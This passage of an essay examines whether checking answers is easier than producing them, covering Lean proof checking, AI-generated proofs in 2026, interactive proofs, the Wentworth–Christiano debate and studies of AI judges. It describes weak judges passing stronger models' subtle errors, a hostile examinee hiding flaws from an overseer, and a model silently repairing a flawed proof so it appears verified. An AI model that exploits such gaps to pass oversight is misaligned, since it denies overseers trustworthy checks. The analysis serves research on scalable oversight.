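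The definition of NP requires a short, easily checked certificate only for yes answers. When no acceptable choice exists, an examinee has no known type of short certificate that would always prove this to the housing officer. Some answers are no easier to check than to find. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means doing the addition again.

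Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no fast method of finding them. Nobody has proved this, and The Register counted more than 100 failed attempts to settle the question by 2017. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about algebraic calculations. The proofs do not settle P versus NP, but after these and other results the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). But in October OpenAI also announced what it called a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve one of the hard problems in NP. If the disproof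 holds, finding such answers may be easier than people thought, though not necessarily easy.

Premise 2 is false whether or not P equals NP, because it concerns what a particular examiner could have done. If P equals NP, a fast factoring method exists, but an examiner who doesn't know it can still check factors they couldn't have found.

A proof that P and NP differ would not give an examiner hard items either. It would mean that for some problems, every algorithm is slow in the worst cases as the inputs get larger, but many other inputs could still be easy. Anyone can see a factor of 8,052, and if the dean's list has only three pairs on it, most random choices of a hundred students will work. Factoring could also turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.

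### Checking a proof without understanding it

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, but checking one by reading it usually takes an expert, and even experts can fail to check a long proof. Proof assistants, of which Lean is the most prominent, address this by having a program do the checking. A mathematician writes down a theorem and every step of its proof so exactly that the program can test whether each step follows from the earlier ones. For example, a proof may go from "*n* is a multiple of 6" and "every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3" to "*n* is a multiple of 3". The program accepts this step because it has a permitted form, and it can check the form without understanding what a multiple is.

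Lean's kernel, which does this testing, is small compared with the proofs it can check. Programmers have also written independent checkers for Lean proofs, and *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* puts the core of one at just over 1,000 lines of code, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. People can read a program of that length, satisfy themselves that it works, and then use it to check proofs they could never read.

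On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked on it with the company's AI model Claude, which he says often outpaced him. The formal version runs to about 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second, day and night. The organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it in a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that no human yet fully understands the proof. Two weeks after the release, Tom's Hardware still described this and the year's other famous AI proofs as unverified. That conflicts with the certification unless "unverified" means that human mathematicians have not yet worked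 through the arguments.

A kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one that people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone enters it into Lean but mistakenly restricts it to even numbers greater than 2 and less than 4. There are no such numbers, so the statement is trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. An examiner who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would believe that someone had proved Goldbach's conjecture.

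Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is far less work than reading the proof, and for a famous problem other people may have done it already. Lean's library contained its own statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Newer or less familiar subjects are riskier. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic warns in the documentation for its VP ≠ VNP proof that Lean does not establish that the formal statements capture everything the paper claims. Anthropic also warns that no human mathematician has checked the proof.

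### When the translator corrects the paper

Even if the formal theorem matches the one in the paper, its formal proof may differ from the paper's proof. People used to translate proofs slowly, by hand. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers who spent a few hours at weekends helping to formalise a single theorem about prime numbers. AI systems now do such work in hours, and they can change the argument while translating it.

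Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use school algebra to show how a flawed written proof can appear to pass a check in Lean. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a proof with a deliberate mistake, factoring the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but the original expression gives 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write that same argument in Lean. The model corrected the factors to (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1) and returned a valid proof. Lean was right to accept it, but an examiner who took Lean's approval as a mark for the written proof would have made a false acceptance.

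Bastounis and his colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an AI model had shown that solutions of these equations can break down, and it released a 166-page paper together with a Lean version. Bastounis and his colleagues compared the two. One intermediate result in the paper uses four extra derivatives (successive rates of change) to control a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean result is therefore weaker, and its proof does not establish the paper's claim. Another estimate differs in both content and argument.

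Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI answered that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, an examiner can rely on the Lean code to know that the theorem is true, but has to check any lemma from the paper separately before using it.

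They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than any problem that a computer can solve. That result covers every possible text, including the most ambiguous, and like P ≠ NP it implies little about a particular case. A mathematician can still compare one estimate in a paper with one estimate in Lean, and the authors did this themselves.

### The 722 manuscripts

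On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. One of them is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an influential conjecture about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

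About 42 percent of the AI's main results came with Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An outsider checking those results needs to trust only Lean's kernel and whoever compared the formal statements with the claims. Somebody has to read the manuscripts to check the rest.

The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company says its own audit found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative admitted about half of the results had gone out without full verification. A proof-checking kernel would have stopped at the wrong sign, because the next line would not have followed.

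Some independent mathematicians could not get far enough into the manuscripts to look for errors. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee, in which she describes a senior colleague who chose a paper on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him for review. He did not say that it was wrong, and if it is right, this would have been a false rejection much like those Schopenhauer complained about, though mostly the fault of the writing. Lee herself gave one of the prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, and got the answer that it was a serious hallucination. That answer came without a certificate, so she has conflicting answers from two AI systems and no better way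 to choose between them.

A group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. Hindustan Times reports that many attendees at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October criticised AI companies for publishing papers that people can hardly read. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, told the meeting that the companies were doing only part of the job.

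Mathematicians had made the same complaint about the Navier-Stokes paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), those who believed the proof was technically correct said they had learnt very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. An examiner can use a certificate to confirm that an answer is right and still have no idea why. That is enough for marking, but it doesn't show whether the result is new or whether it matters.

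### The colour-blind examiner

Some claims have no certificate that the examinee could write down, but an examiner can still test them by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind examiner has two balls that look identical to him, and the examinee says that one is red and the other green. No written statement would convince the examiner. He shows the examinee one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind his back and randomly decides whether to swap the balls. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

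If the examinee can see the difference, she will be right every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right in each round. The chance of guessing right in 20 rounds in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The examiner never sees the colours and could not have answered the question if somebody else had held the balls, but he can mark her answers because he knows whether he switched the balls.

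The examiner uses a coin because his own choices may fall into a pattern that a clever examinee could learn. Twenty right answers show that she can tell the balls apart, but she may not be doing it by colour. If one ball has a scratch that the examiner hasn't noticed, an examinee who cannot see colours either could use it to pass the test.

He also has to decide how many mistakes to allow. Suppose she can see the colours but gets distracted and answers correctly only 95 percent of the time. If he insists on 20 right answers out of 20, he will reject her about 64 percent of the time. If he accepts 18 or more, he will reject her only about 8 percent of the time, but a guesser's chance of passing rises to about 1 in 5,000. More rounds would make both errors less likely.

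Computer scientists have applied the same idea to mathematics. Take two networks, each with 30 points and lines joining some of them, and suppose the examinee claims that they are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. There are about 2.7 × 10³² relabellings to rule out. The examiner secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks which of the two it was. If the networks are different, an examinee with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same network with different labels, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, and she has to guess. The examiner can therefore become convinced that something does not exist, which certificates of the dormitory kind often cannot show.

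### Questioning a far stronger examinee

An exchange like this is an interactive proof. The examiner has limited time and can use random numbers, and there is no limit on the examinee's computing power. If the claim is true, a capable and honest examinee must be able to convince the examiner with high probability. If it is false, no examinee may have more than a small chance of doing so. Computer scientists call the class of problems with such proofs IP.

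In 1990 Adi Shamir completed a proof that IP is the same class as PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, using memory no greater than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think that PSPACE is much larger than NP. One of its problems is to determine who can force a win from a given position in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, which can be of any size. A written winning strategy would need a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent, and could take longer than the age of the universe to read. By Shamir's theorem, an examinee who had worked out the winner could convince a much weaker examiner in a reasonable number of questions.

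The method turns the problem into a claim about a calculation that is too long for the examiner to carry out. A small example shows how the examiner catches a lie. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the expression 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy* has four possible values, 0, 2, 1 and 6, which add up to 9. Suppose a dishonest examinee claims that the total is 10, and the examiner has time to work out the expression only once.

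1. He asks for a formula that gives, for any *x*, the sum of the values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. The true formula is 7*x* + 1. It gives 1 and 8 at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which add up to 9, so sending it would expose her. She sends 8*x* + 1 instead, which gives 1 and 9.
2. He picks a value of *x* at random from a million numbers, say 5. Her formula gives 41, and the true one gives 36. She now has to defend 41.
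3. He asks for a formula that gives the value of the expression for any *y* when *x* is 5. The true one is 16*y* + 10. She needs one whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41, and sends 21*y* + 10.
4. He picks a random *y*, say 7. Her formula gives 157. He puts *x* = 5 and *y* = 7 into the original expression, gets 122, and rejects her claim.

Each false formula is a straight line that differs from the true line, and two different lines cross at most once. She escapes detection only if one of the examiner's random numbers falls on a crossing, a chance of at most one in a million per round. With 100 unknowns instead of two, the full sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the examiner would still need only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the expression. Her chance of escaping detection would be at most 1 in 10,000, and he could reduce that chance by choosing from a larger range of numbers. Shamir's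 full method detects lies for the same reason, though it also has to deal with curves that cross more than once.

Her chance of escaping detection doesn't depend on her intelligence, because she has to commit to each formula before she knows which number he will pick, and no amount of thought will let her predict a fair random choice. On problems of this kind, an examiner can therefore rule out false acceptance almost entirely, even if he cannot imagine the examinee's abilities. Researchers who study debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them have used this theorem as a model.

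The protection against false rejection is weaker because it depends on the examinee's ability. An honest examinee can convince the examiner only if she can do the required computation, and for the hardest problems in PSPACE that may be beyond any computer anyone could build. She could therefore be far more intelligent than a human examiner and still fail to convince him of a true claim.

The theorem also covers only problems that somebody has specified exactly. The examiner caught the lie about the sum because he could put 5 and 7 into the expression himself. In the dormitory problem, the dean's list of pairs determines which choices are acceptable. If the dean asked instead for the hundred students who would be happiest living together, nobody could write down an expression for the examiner to evaluate at the end.

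## When checking is nearly as hard as answering

Most of the work that people hand to experts is hard to check, like a choice of the hundred students who would be happiest together. A legal opinion, a house renovation or a long computer program has no quick test like the multiplication that confirms a number's factors. Researchers disagree about how much easier such work is to check than to do. The answer matters most to people who hope to delegate work to AI systems more capable than themselves.

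### Leike and Wentworth

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. For example, shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and employers would have little reason to hire people if assessing their work took as long as doing it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he imagines an AI that writes a whole codebase. People would struggle to find the subtle bugs in it, but if a second AI pointed to a possible bug, they could confirm it much more easily than they could find it themselves.

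In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the idea that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. He thinks people get this intuition from problems in NP. Answers to those problems are easy to check by definition, so the problems don't show that checking is easier in general.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

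Several readers objected that Wentworth was comparing two different tasks. A program's author can choose any program that halts, while the examiner has to judge every program that anyone might submit. An examiner who receives the program that prints "hello" can see at once that it halts. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, compared the example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can satisfy the request with a twelve-inch pile. An examiner who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to check it, but he can ask for a taller pile instead.

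One reader suggested the product of two primes as a better example. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to check. The person who made it can share the primes, though, which makes the check easy again. The author of a halting program can similarly explain why it halts. In both cases, checking is hard because the examiner lacks information that the author could share.

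Wentworth answered that an examinee may be trying to deceive. The examiner's check then has to work on any answer, because a hostile examinee will look for ones that get past it. Asking for more doesn't help an examiner who has noticed nothing wrong. Christiano agreed that a cheat can hide a flaw in one place while the examiner has to watch everywhere, but he expected that someone else could point out the flaw and that the examiner would then recognise it. He had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they knew where to look.

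Wentworth found this weak evidence, because if people couldn't recognise some flaws even when shown them, nobody would have a list of those flaws. Christiano replied that software offers a way round this, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows the explanation. He is right about software, but nobody can give a similar demonstration of a flaw in a thirty-year pension plan until people start to retire.

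### Refusing what one cannot check

Christiano's advice to send back anything too hard to check is common practice. A reader of Wentworth's post observed that most websites don't let visitors post ordinary HTML, the code web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that a piece of it is harmless. They accept a simpler format instead.

Rejecting any answer you can't check is a good rule for a customer, but it can mislead an examiner. Suppose an examinee writes 20 programs, all correct, and the examiner can follow only 12 of them. If he rejects the rest, she scores 60 percent. A less able examinee who writes 20 simple programs, 15 of them correct, scores 75 percent. The examiner has accepted no incorrect programs, but he has ranked the two examinees in the wrong order. He can still state a minimum for each. The first, for example, has shown that she can write at least 12 correct programs.

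*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces Wentworth's wider disagreement with Christiano to how easy verification is. As evidence, Wentworth cites the goods in his own house, many of which he believes have flaws he didn't notice when he bought them. Critics answered that hidden flaws in a refrigerator show only that checking one isn't *easy*. To show that checking isn't *easier* than making, Wentworth would have to argue that he could build a better refrigerator with less effort than it takes to notice the flaws.

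The critics are right about what Leike claimed. But an examiner needs checking to be feasible as well as easier than answering. If a design takes a team of engineers ten years to produce and one year to check, checking is ten times easier, but a buyer who has only an afternoon still can't do it.

### Checking the checker

A buyer who can't check the work might ask for a plan for checking it. Wentworth answers this suggestion with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. On a flat sheet, at most two lines can be perpendicular to each other, but the client doesn't know enough geometry to see that her request is impossible. Wentworth argues that if she can't judge a drawing, she can't judge a plan for checking drawings either, and a plan for checking such plans would be even further from anything she understands.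 She would do better to try drawing the lines herself.

The regress ends if somebody finds a checking method that the buyer can understand without understanding the work. Louis XV of France could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but in his day nobody had a standard way to test whether a medicine worked. A modern health minister who knows no immunology can understand why researchers give a vaccine to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and count how many in each half fall ill. The minister has to understand the method only once to use it for every later vaccine, though someone must still check that the researchers ran each trial honestly.

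Wentworth's argument therefore applies to fields that have no test of this kind. In those fields, his advice to learn some of the subject is sound but hard to follow when the examinee knows things no human does.

### What makes work checkable

Wei lists five properties of tasks that are easy to check, because he expects AI developers to succeed soonest at training models on such tasks:

- everyone agrees on what a good answer is;
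- a check takes a few seconds;
- many answers can go through the check at once;
- the result follows the quality of the answer closely;
- the check can show how good an answer is, so that answers to one problem can be ranked.

Factoring has the first four properties but lacks the fifth, because a proposed factor either divides the number or doesn't. An examiner can do without the fifth by using many items and counting the successes. He can also pay for a slow check if the answer matters enough, but paying more doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as good.

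Some answers take far longer to check than to produce. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose and years to test. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it, especially if the writer didn't care whether the statements were true.

An examiner can often make checking easier by preparing for it. With a set of test cases, he can check a program by running it, without reading the code. But the tests have to cover enough cases. If a program is supposed to put names in alphabetical order and he tests it only on lists of three names, he could pass it even if it fails on every longer list.

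Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. But a layperson who sees the photographs load still can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely, so her quick check covers only part of working properly.

### Four kinds of claim

Much of the dispute becomes clearer if one asks what short certificate, if any, could support a claim.

An examinee can usually support a claim that something *exists* by showing an example, such as a factor of a number, an acceptable list of students or an input that crashes a program. The examiner may need help to understand the example, but he knows what to check.

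A claim that there is *no flaw anywhere* is much harder to support. Suppose a program has 20 security holes, and a reviewer has a 90 percent chance of noticing each one. She is almost certain to find some, but her chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A single remaining hole may be enough for an attacker. Wentworth says that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He says that if the penalty for missing an error were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that most delegation requires only a reasonable chance of catching problems.

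A formal proof can sometimes serve as the missing certificate, but somebody has to write down exactly what counts as a flaw. Wentworth argues that for ordinary software, this usually takes about as much work as writing the program.

A *forecast* can't be checked until its date arrives. The novice who waited for the eclipse didn't have to wait long, but most people who want to judge a forecast about the climate in 2100 will die before then. Forecasts that give probabilities also take many outcomes to check. To tell whether the events that a forecaster rates at 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time rather than 60, an examiner needs roughly a hundred of them. Somebody who forecasts wars or financial crises may not live long enough to supply that many.

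*Matters of taste* may have no certificate. When an architect shows a client two kitchen designs, the client is the best judge of which one they prefer, but neither their preference nor another architect's settles which is better designed.

Legal judgement lies somewhere between taste and proof. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how three AI models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90. When another AI model graded their work, its marks differed substantially from the committee's. The committee sets the standard for this exam, so the AI grader failed as a substitute. But if two experienced judges disagreed about the same written ruling, there might be no further evidence to settle which of them was wrong.

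### Judges who cannot answer the question

Experiments in which AI models grade other AI models give the best measurements of how much a judge's own ability matters, because researchers can have judges of very different strength grade thousands of answers. These experiments also provide the strongest evidence for premise 2, that an examiner can grade only what it could have answered.

For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with reference answers. They then marked 1,200 answers that AI models gave to these questions and to some from an older benchmark. When AI judges marked the same answers without a correct reference answer, they agreed closely with the professionals only on questions that the judges could answer themselves.

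One question in the *No Free Labels* data shows how this can happen. A company buys equipment for $10 million, expects it to last five years, and revalues it at $12 million after one year. The examinee must work out how the accounts should show this. If the company spreads the cost evenly over the five years, the equipment is worth $8 million in its books after one year, so the gain is $4 million. A judge who forgets about depreciation will expect a gain of $2 million, and would fail the right answer and pass an examinee who made the same mistake. This answer can't be checked by multiplying, and the obvious way to check it is to work it out.

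Giving the judges answers written by the professionals largely solved the problem. Having a judge write its own reference answer first helped only on questions it answered correctly. For questions like these, good reference answers help more than a stronger judge does, since a weaker judge with the professionals' answers agreed with the professionals more closely than a stronger judge with AI-written ones.

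A judge that knows the subject can also catch mistakes in the answer key. In one trial, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, graded an answer about two kinds of retirement product using a key that had swapped their definitions. It detected the swap and marked the answer correct. A judge that didn't know the subject would probably have followed the key and wrongly rejected the answer.

Premise 2 still fails as a universal claim despite Krumdick and his colleagues' results, because a judge with an answer key can grade questions it couldn't have answered. But someone had to be able to write that key, and when no available expert can answer the question, the examiner has to get a key some other way.

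### Stronger examinees make better mistakes

A judge's accuracy also depends on who gave the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model also judged answers from all 15 without an answer key. The researchers had the key, so they could count each judge's errors.

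Most judges accepted most of the right answers, and slightly more when the answers came from stronger models. They were much worse at catching wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder questions can't explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

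Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that show on the surface. A strong model may overlook a case near the start and then reason consistently from there, so its solution looks sound even though the answer is wrong. The researchers used another AI model to count surface errors across many solutions, and it found fewer as the models got stronger.

This breaks the assumption that the judge makes errors at the same rates with both examinees, which allowed even a poor judge to rank them correctly. Suppose two examinees are each right half the time, and the judge fails 10 percent of right answers from either. If it passes 32 percent of the first examinee's wrong answers and 83 percent of the second's, their scores will be 61 and 86.5 percent, even though they are equally accurate.

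Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's own problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved on 40 to 50 percent of attempts. On these problems, the judge's accuracy rose steadily with its ability. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of right answers the judge passed and the share of wrong answers it failed, so a judge that guessed would score 50 percent.

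On hard problems, which the models solved on 10 to 30 percent of attempts, greater ability improved the judges' accuracy much less. In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent. In the other two subjects, stronger judges did hardly any better than weaker ones, and on hard reasoning problems the judges did worse than guessing. On easy problems, accuracy rose steadily until the judge could solve about 90 percent of them, then rose sharply with small further gains in ability.

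Difficulty mainly affected whether judges recognised right answers. Judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, much as Dunning believes people grade others against their own answers. In 39.1 percent of the cases where a judge rejected a right answer to a hard problem, the judge's own solution contained a mistake. An AI model identified these mistakes, so the exact percentage depends on how well that model checks mathematics.

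A stronger judge is therefore not always worth paying for. Zhou and colleagues used judges as filters, keeping only the answers that a judge passed. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the accuracy gap between a smaller and a larger model of the same family from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught so many of the smaller model's mistakes. But filtering the strongest models' answers raised their accuracy by at most about 10 points, and GPT-4o did little better at this than a small open model.

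All 15 models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so today's judges will have different error rates. The finding that stronger examinees' mistakes are harder to catch is more likely to last, since it also held for newer models that reason at length before they answer. This is a problem for an examiner who hopes to measure a more able examinee by reading its work, because he is more likely to accept its wrong answers than those of a weaker examinee.

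### What a weak judge can save

Even an unreliable judge might be useful if experts' marks were used to correct its results. Suppose an examiner wants to know what share of a model's answers are right, and would need experts to mark 1,000 of them for a precise enough estimate. He could instead have an AI judge mark a huge number of answers and have experts mark a small random sample of them. He could then compare the two sets of marks on the sample to estimate the judge's bias, and subtract that bias from the judge's overall result.

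Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how many expert labels this can save in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the examined model is right, then no unbiased method (one whose estimates are right on average) can reduce the 1,000 expert labels below 500, however many answers the judge marks.

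Suppose the model is right on 900 of every 1,000 answers, and the judge agrees with the experts on 900 of every 1,000. The judge makes as many mistakes as the model. In a favourable case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Every answer it accepts is then right, but so are half of the 200 it rejects.

The number of labels needed is proportional to the variance, a measure of uncertainty that equals *p*(1 − *p*) for a result with probability *p*. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With the judge, the variance is 0 for the 80 percent of answers that it passes and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, for the 20 percent that it fails. The weighted average is 0.05, so the examiner still needs about 1,000 × 0.05/0.09, or 556, labels. If the model and the judge were both closer to perfect, the number would fall towards 500.

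The examiner saves far fewer labels in less favourable cases. Suppose the judge catches only 17 of the 100 wrong answers, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B caught Qwen3-32B's mistakes, and also fails 17 right ones. It still agrees with the experts on 900 of the 1,000 answers. But 83 of the 966 answers it passes are wrong, so a pass is only weak evidence that an answer is right, and by the same calculation the examiner needs about 937 labels. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with the experts 90 percent of the time and would save no labels, so a high rate of agreement is a poor reason to trust a judge.

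Without expert labels, a judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the examiner uses its answers as the key. Examinee A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, while examinee B gets all 100 right. A matches the key on 90 questions, the 80 that A and the judge both got right and the 10 that both got wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. B matches it on only 80. Dorner and colleagues show that this reversal always happens on such questions when every examinee is right wherever the judge is. The effect is less regular when questions have several choices, but when they used Llama 3 70B to grade ten leading models on a multiple-choice benchmark, the order changed a great deal, although the judge was right on 79 percent of the questions.

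In tests of pass-or-fail judging on two benchmarks, the possible saving was more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and it was often far smaller. The theorem doesn't depend on the judge being an AI, so it also applies to people marking the work of an examinee that knows more than they do.

The limit assumes that the judge finds marking about as hard as the examinee finds answering. An examiner who checks a factorization by multiplying the factors makes almost no mistakes, so the limit doesn't apply to him. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the examinee, the limit becomes a factor of twenty, which would bring 1,000 labels down to as few as 50. Better checking can therefore save far more labels than a larger number of poor judgements can.

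Another way around the theorem is to accept a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the expert labels to estimate a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then rules out estimates that would require rates outside it. This reduced the average squared error of the estimates by up to about 9 percent compared with other methods. Treating answers separately according to the judge's confidence reduced it by up to 30 percent compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels, but the method still needs some.

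### When right answers are rare

An examiner may care less about a model's overall score than about whether one accepted answer is right. That depends on how common right answers are, as well as on the judge. If *p* is again the share of right answers, *a* the rate of false acceptance and *r* the rate of false rejection, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is:

(1 − *p*)*a* / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

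Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones. On a set of fairly easy questions, an examinee gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The judge accepts the 200 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 5 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. On a harder set, the examinee gives 5 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The judge accepts the 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so about 67 percent of the accepted answers are wrong.

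The judge is equally good in both cases, but an examiner who found that its approvals were right 95 percent of the time on the easy questions would be badly mistaken to expect the same on the hard ones. In practice the result would probably be worse, since judges also reject more right answers as questions get harder. If this judge rejected 2 of the 5 right answers, 10 of the 13 answers it accepted would be wrong.

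The judge would have to pass only one wrong answer in a thousand to bring the share of wrong answers on the hard set down to about 2 percent. Few people who mark essays or legal opinions could come near that rate. The problem disappears only if no wrong answer can pass, as with factoring.

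## Setting questions the examiner cannot solve

An examiner who knows the right answer beforehand doesn't have to judge unfamiliar work. This can help even when the examinees are abler than the examiner. An examiner who spends a month on an item can use it to rank people who have an hour to answer it, and an examiner who builds an item from its answer never has to solve it. According to premise 3 of the answer-key argument, knowing the answer is no help with abler examinees because they will all get right any item the examiner could have answered, but that assumes everyone faces the item under the same conditions.

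### More time, more people and better tools

Suppose a chess teacher leaves a chess program running overnight and finds a position in which one unlikely-looking move wins. He then gives several grandmasters ten minutes each to find the move. They all play far better than he does, but only some of them find it, so the position distinguishes between them. With the program's help he could answer it himself, so premise 3 is false. But the method works only while the teacher has an advantage, because grandmasters with the same program would all find the move.

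Mathematicians have seen this advantage shrink. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in spring 2026. Each had a single answer, such as a number or a formula, that would be hard to guess. The writers could draw on years of work in their specialities and use computer algebra, while the AI models at first could neither search the web nor run code.

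In May the best model solved 44 of the questions in a single attempt. In September two newer models solved 91 each, and by then models had solved all but one of the questions at least once. Part of the rise came from tools, because the September models could search the web and most could run code. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68 questions without running code and 90 with it. Stump and colleagues conclude that questions of this kind, based on published research, have reached their limits as a test of the best models.

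The number of attempts also matters, because a weaker model with more attempts can solve a question that a stronger model fails. Four questions went unsolved in September, but weaker models had solved two of them in May, with a larger allowance of 20 attempts per question.

Making items harder by making them longer also takes a lot of human time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take that long. A model that completed 3 of those 5 could have a true success rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 percent. More long tasks would narrow the range, but someone would have to spend at least two working days on each one to time it.

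### Planted answers

An examiner can set a factoring problem by picking two primes and multiplying them. He can then mark any reply by comparing it with those primes, even if he could never have factored the product.

The answer-key argument fails whether or not knowing a planted answer counts as being able to answer the item. If it counts, premise 3 is false, because the item can be too hard for people far more able than this examiner. If it doesn't, premise 2 is false, because he can grade an item he could not have answered.

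A planted answer may not be the only right one, though. If an examiner writes 1, 2, 4 with doubling in mind, he will mark 8 as the correct next number. An examinee who adds 1, then 2, then 3 will answer 7, and has as good a case. The examiner also has trouble telling how hard the item is, since he never had to look for the answer.

Hernández-Orallo designed his test, C-test ONE, to deal with both problems. The examinee sees the beginning of a sequence and has to supply the next five terms. One item begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, and the next term is enu6. The terms follow the months in order, and each consists of the last three letters of the month's name in reverse, followed by the term's position in the sequence.

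### Difficulty in bits

The test measures difficulty with *Kt*, a quantity named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin. For a sequence *x*, it is the smallest value of this sum over all the programs *p* that produce *x*:

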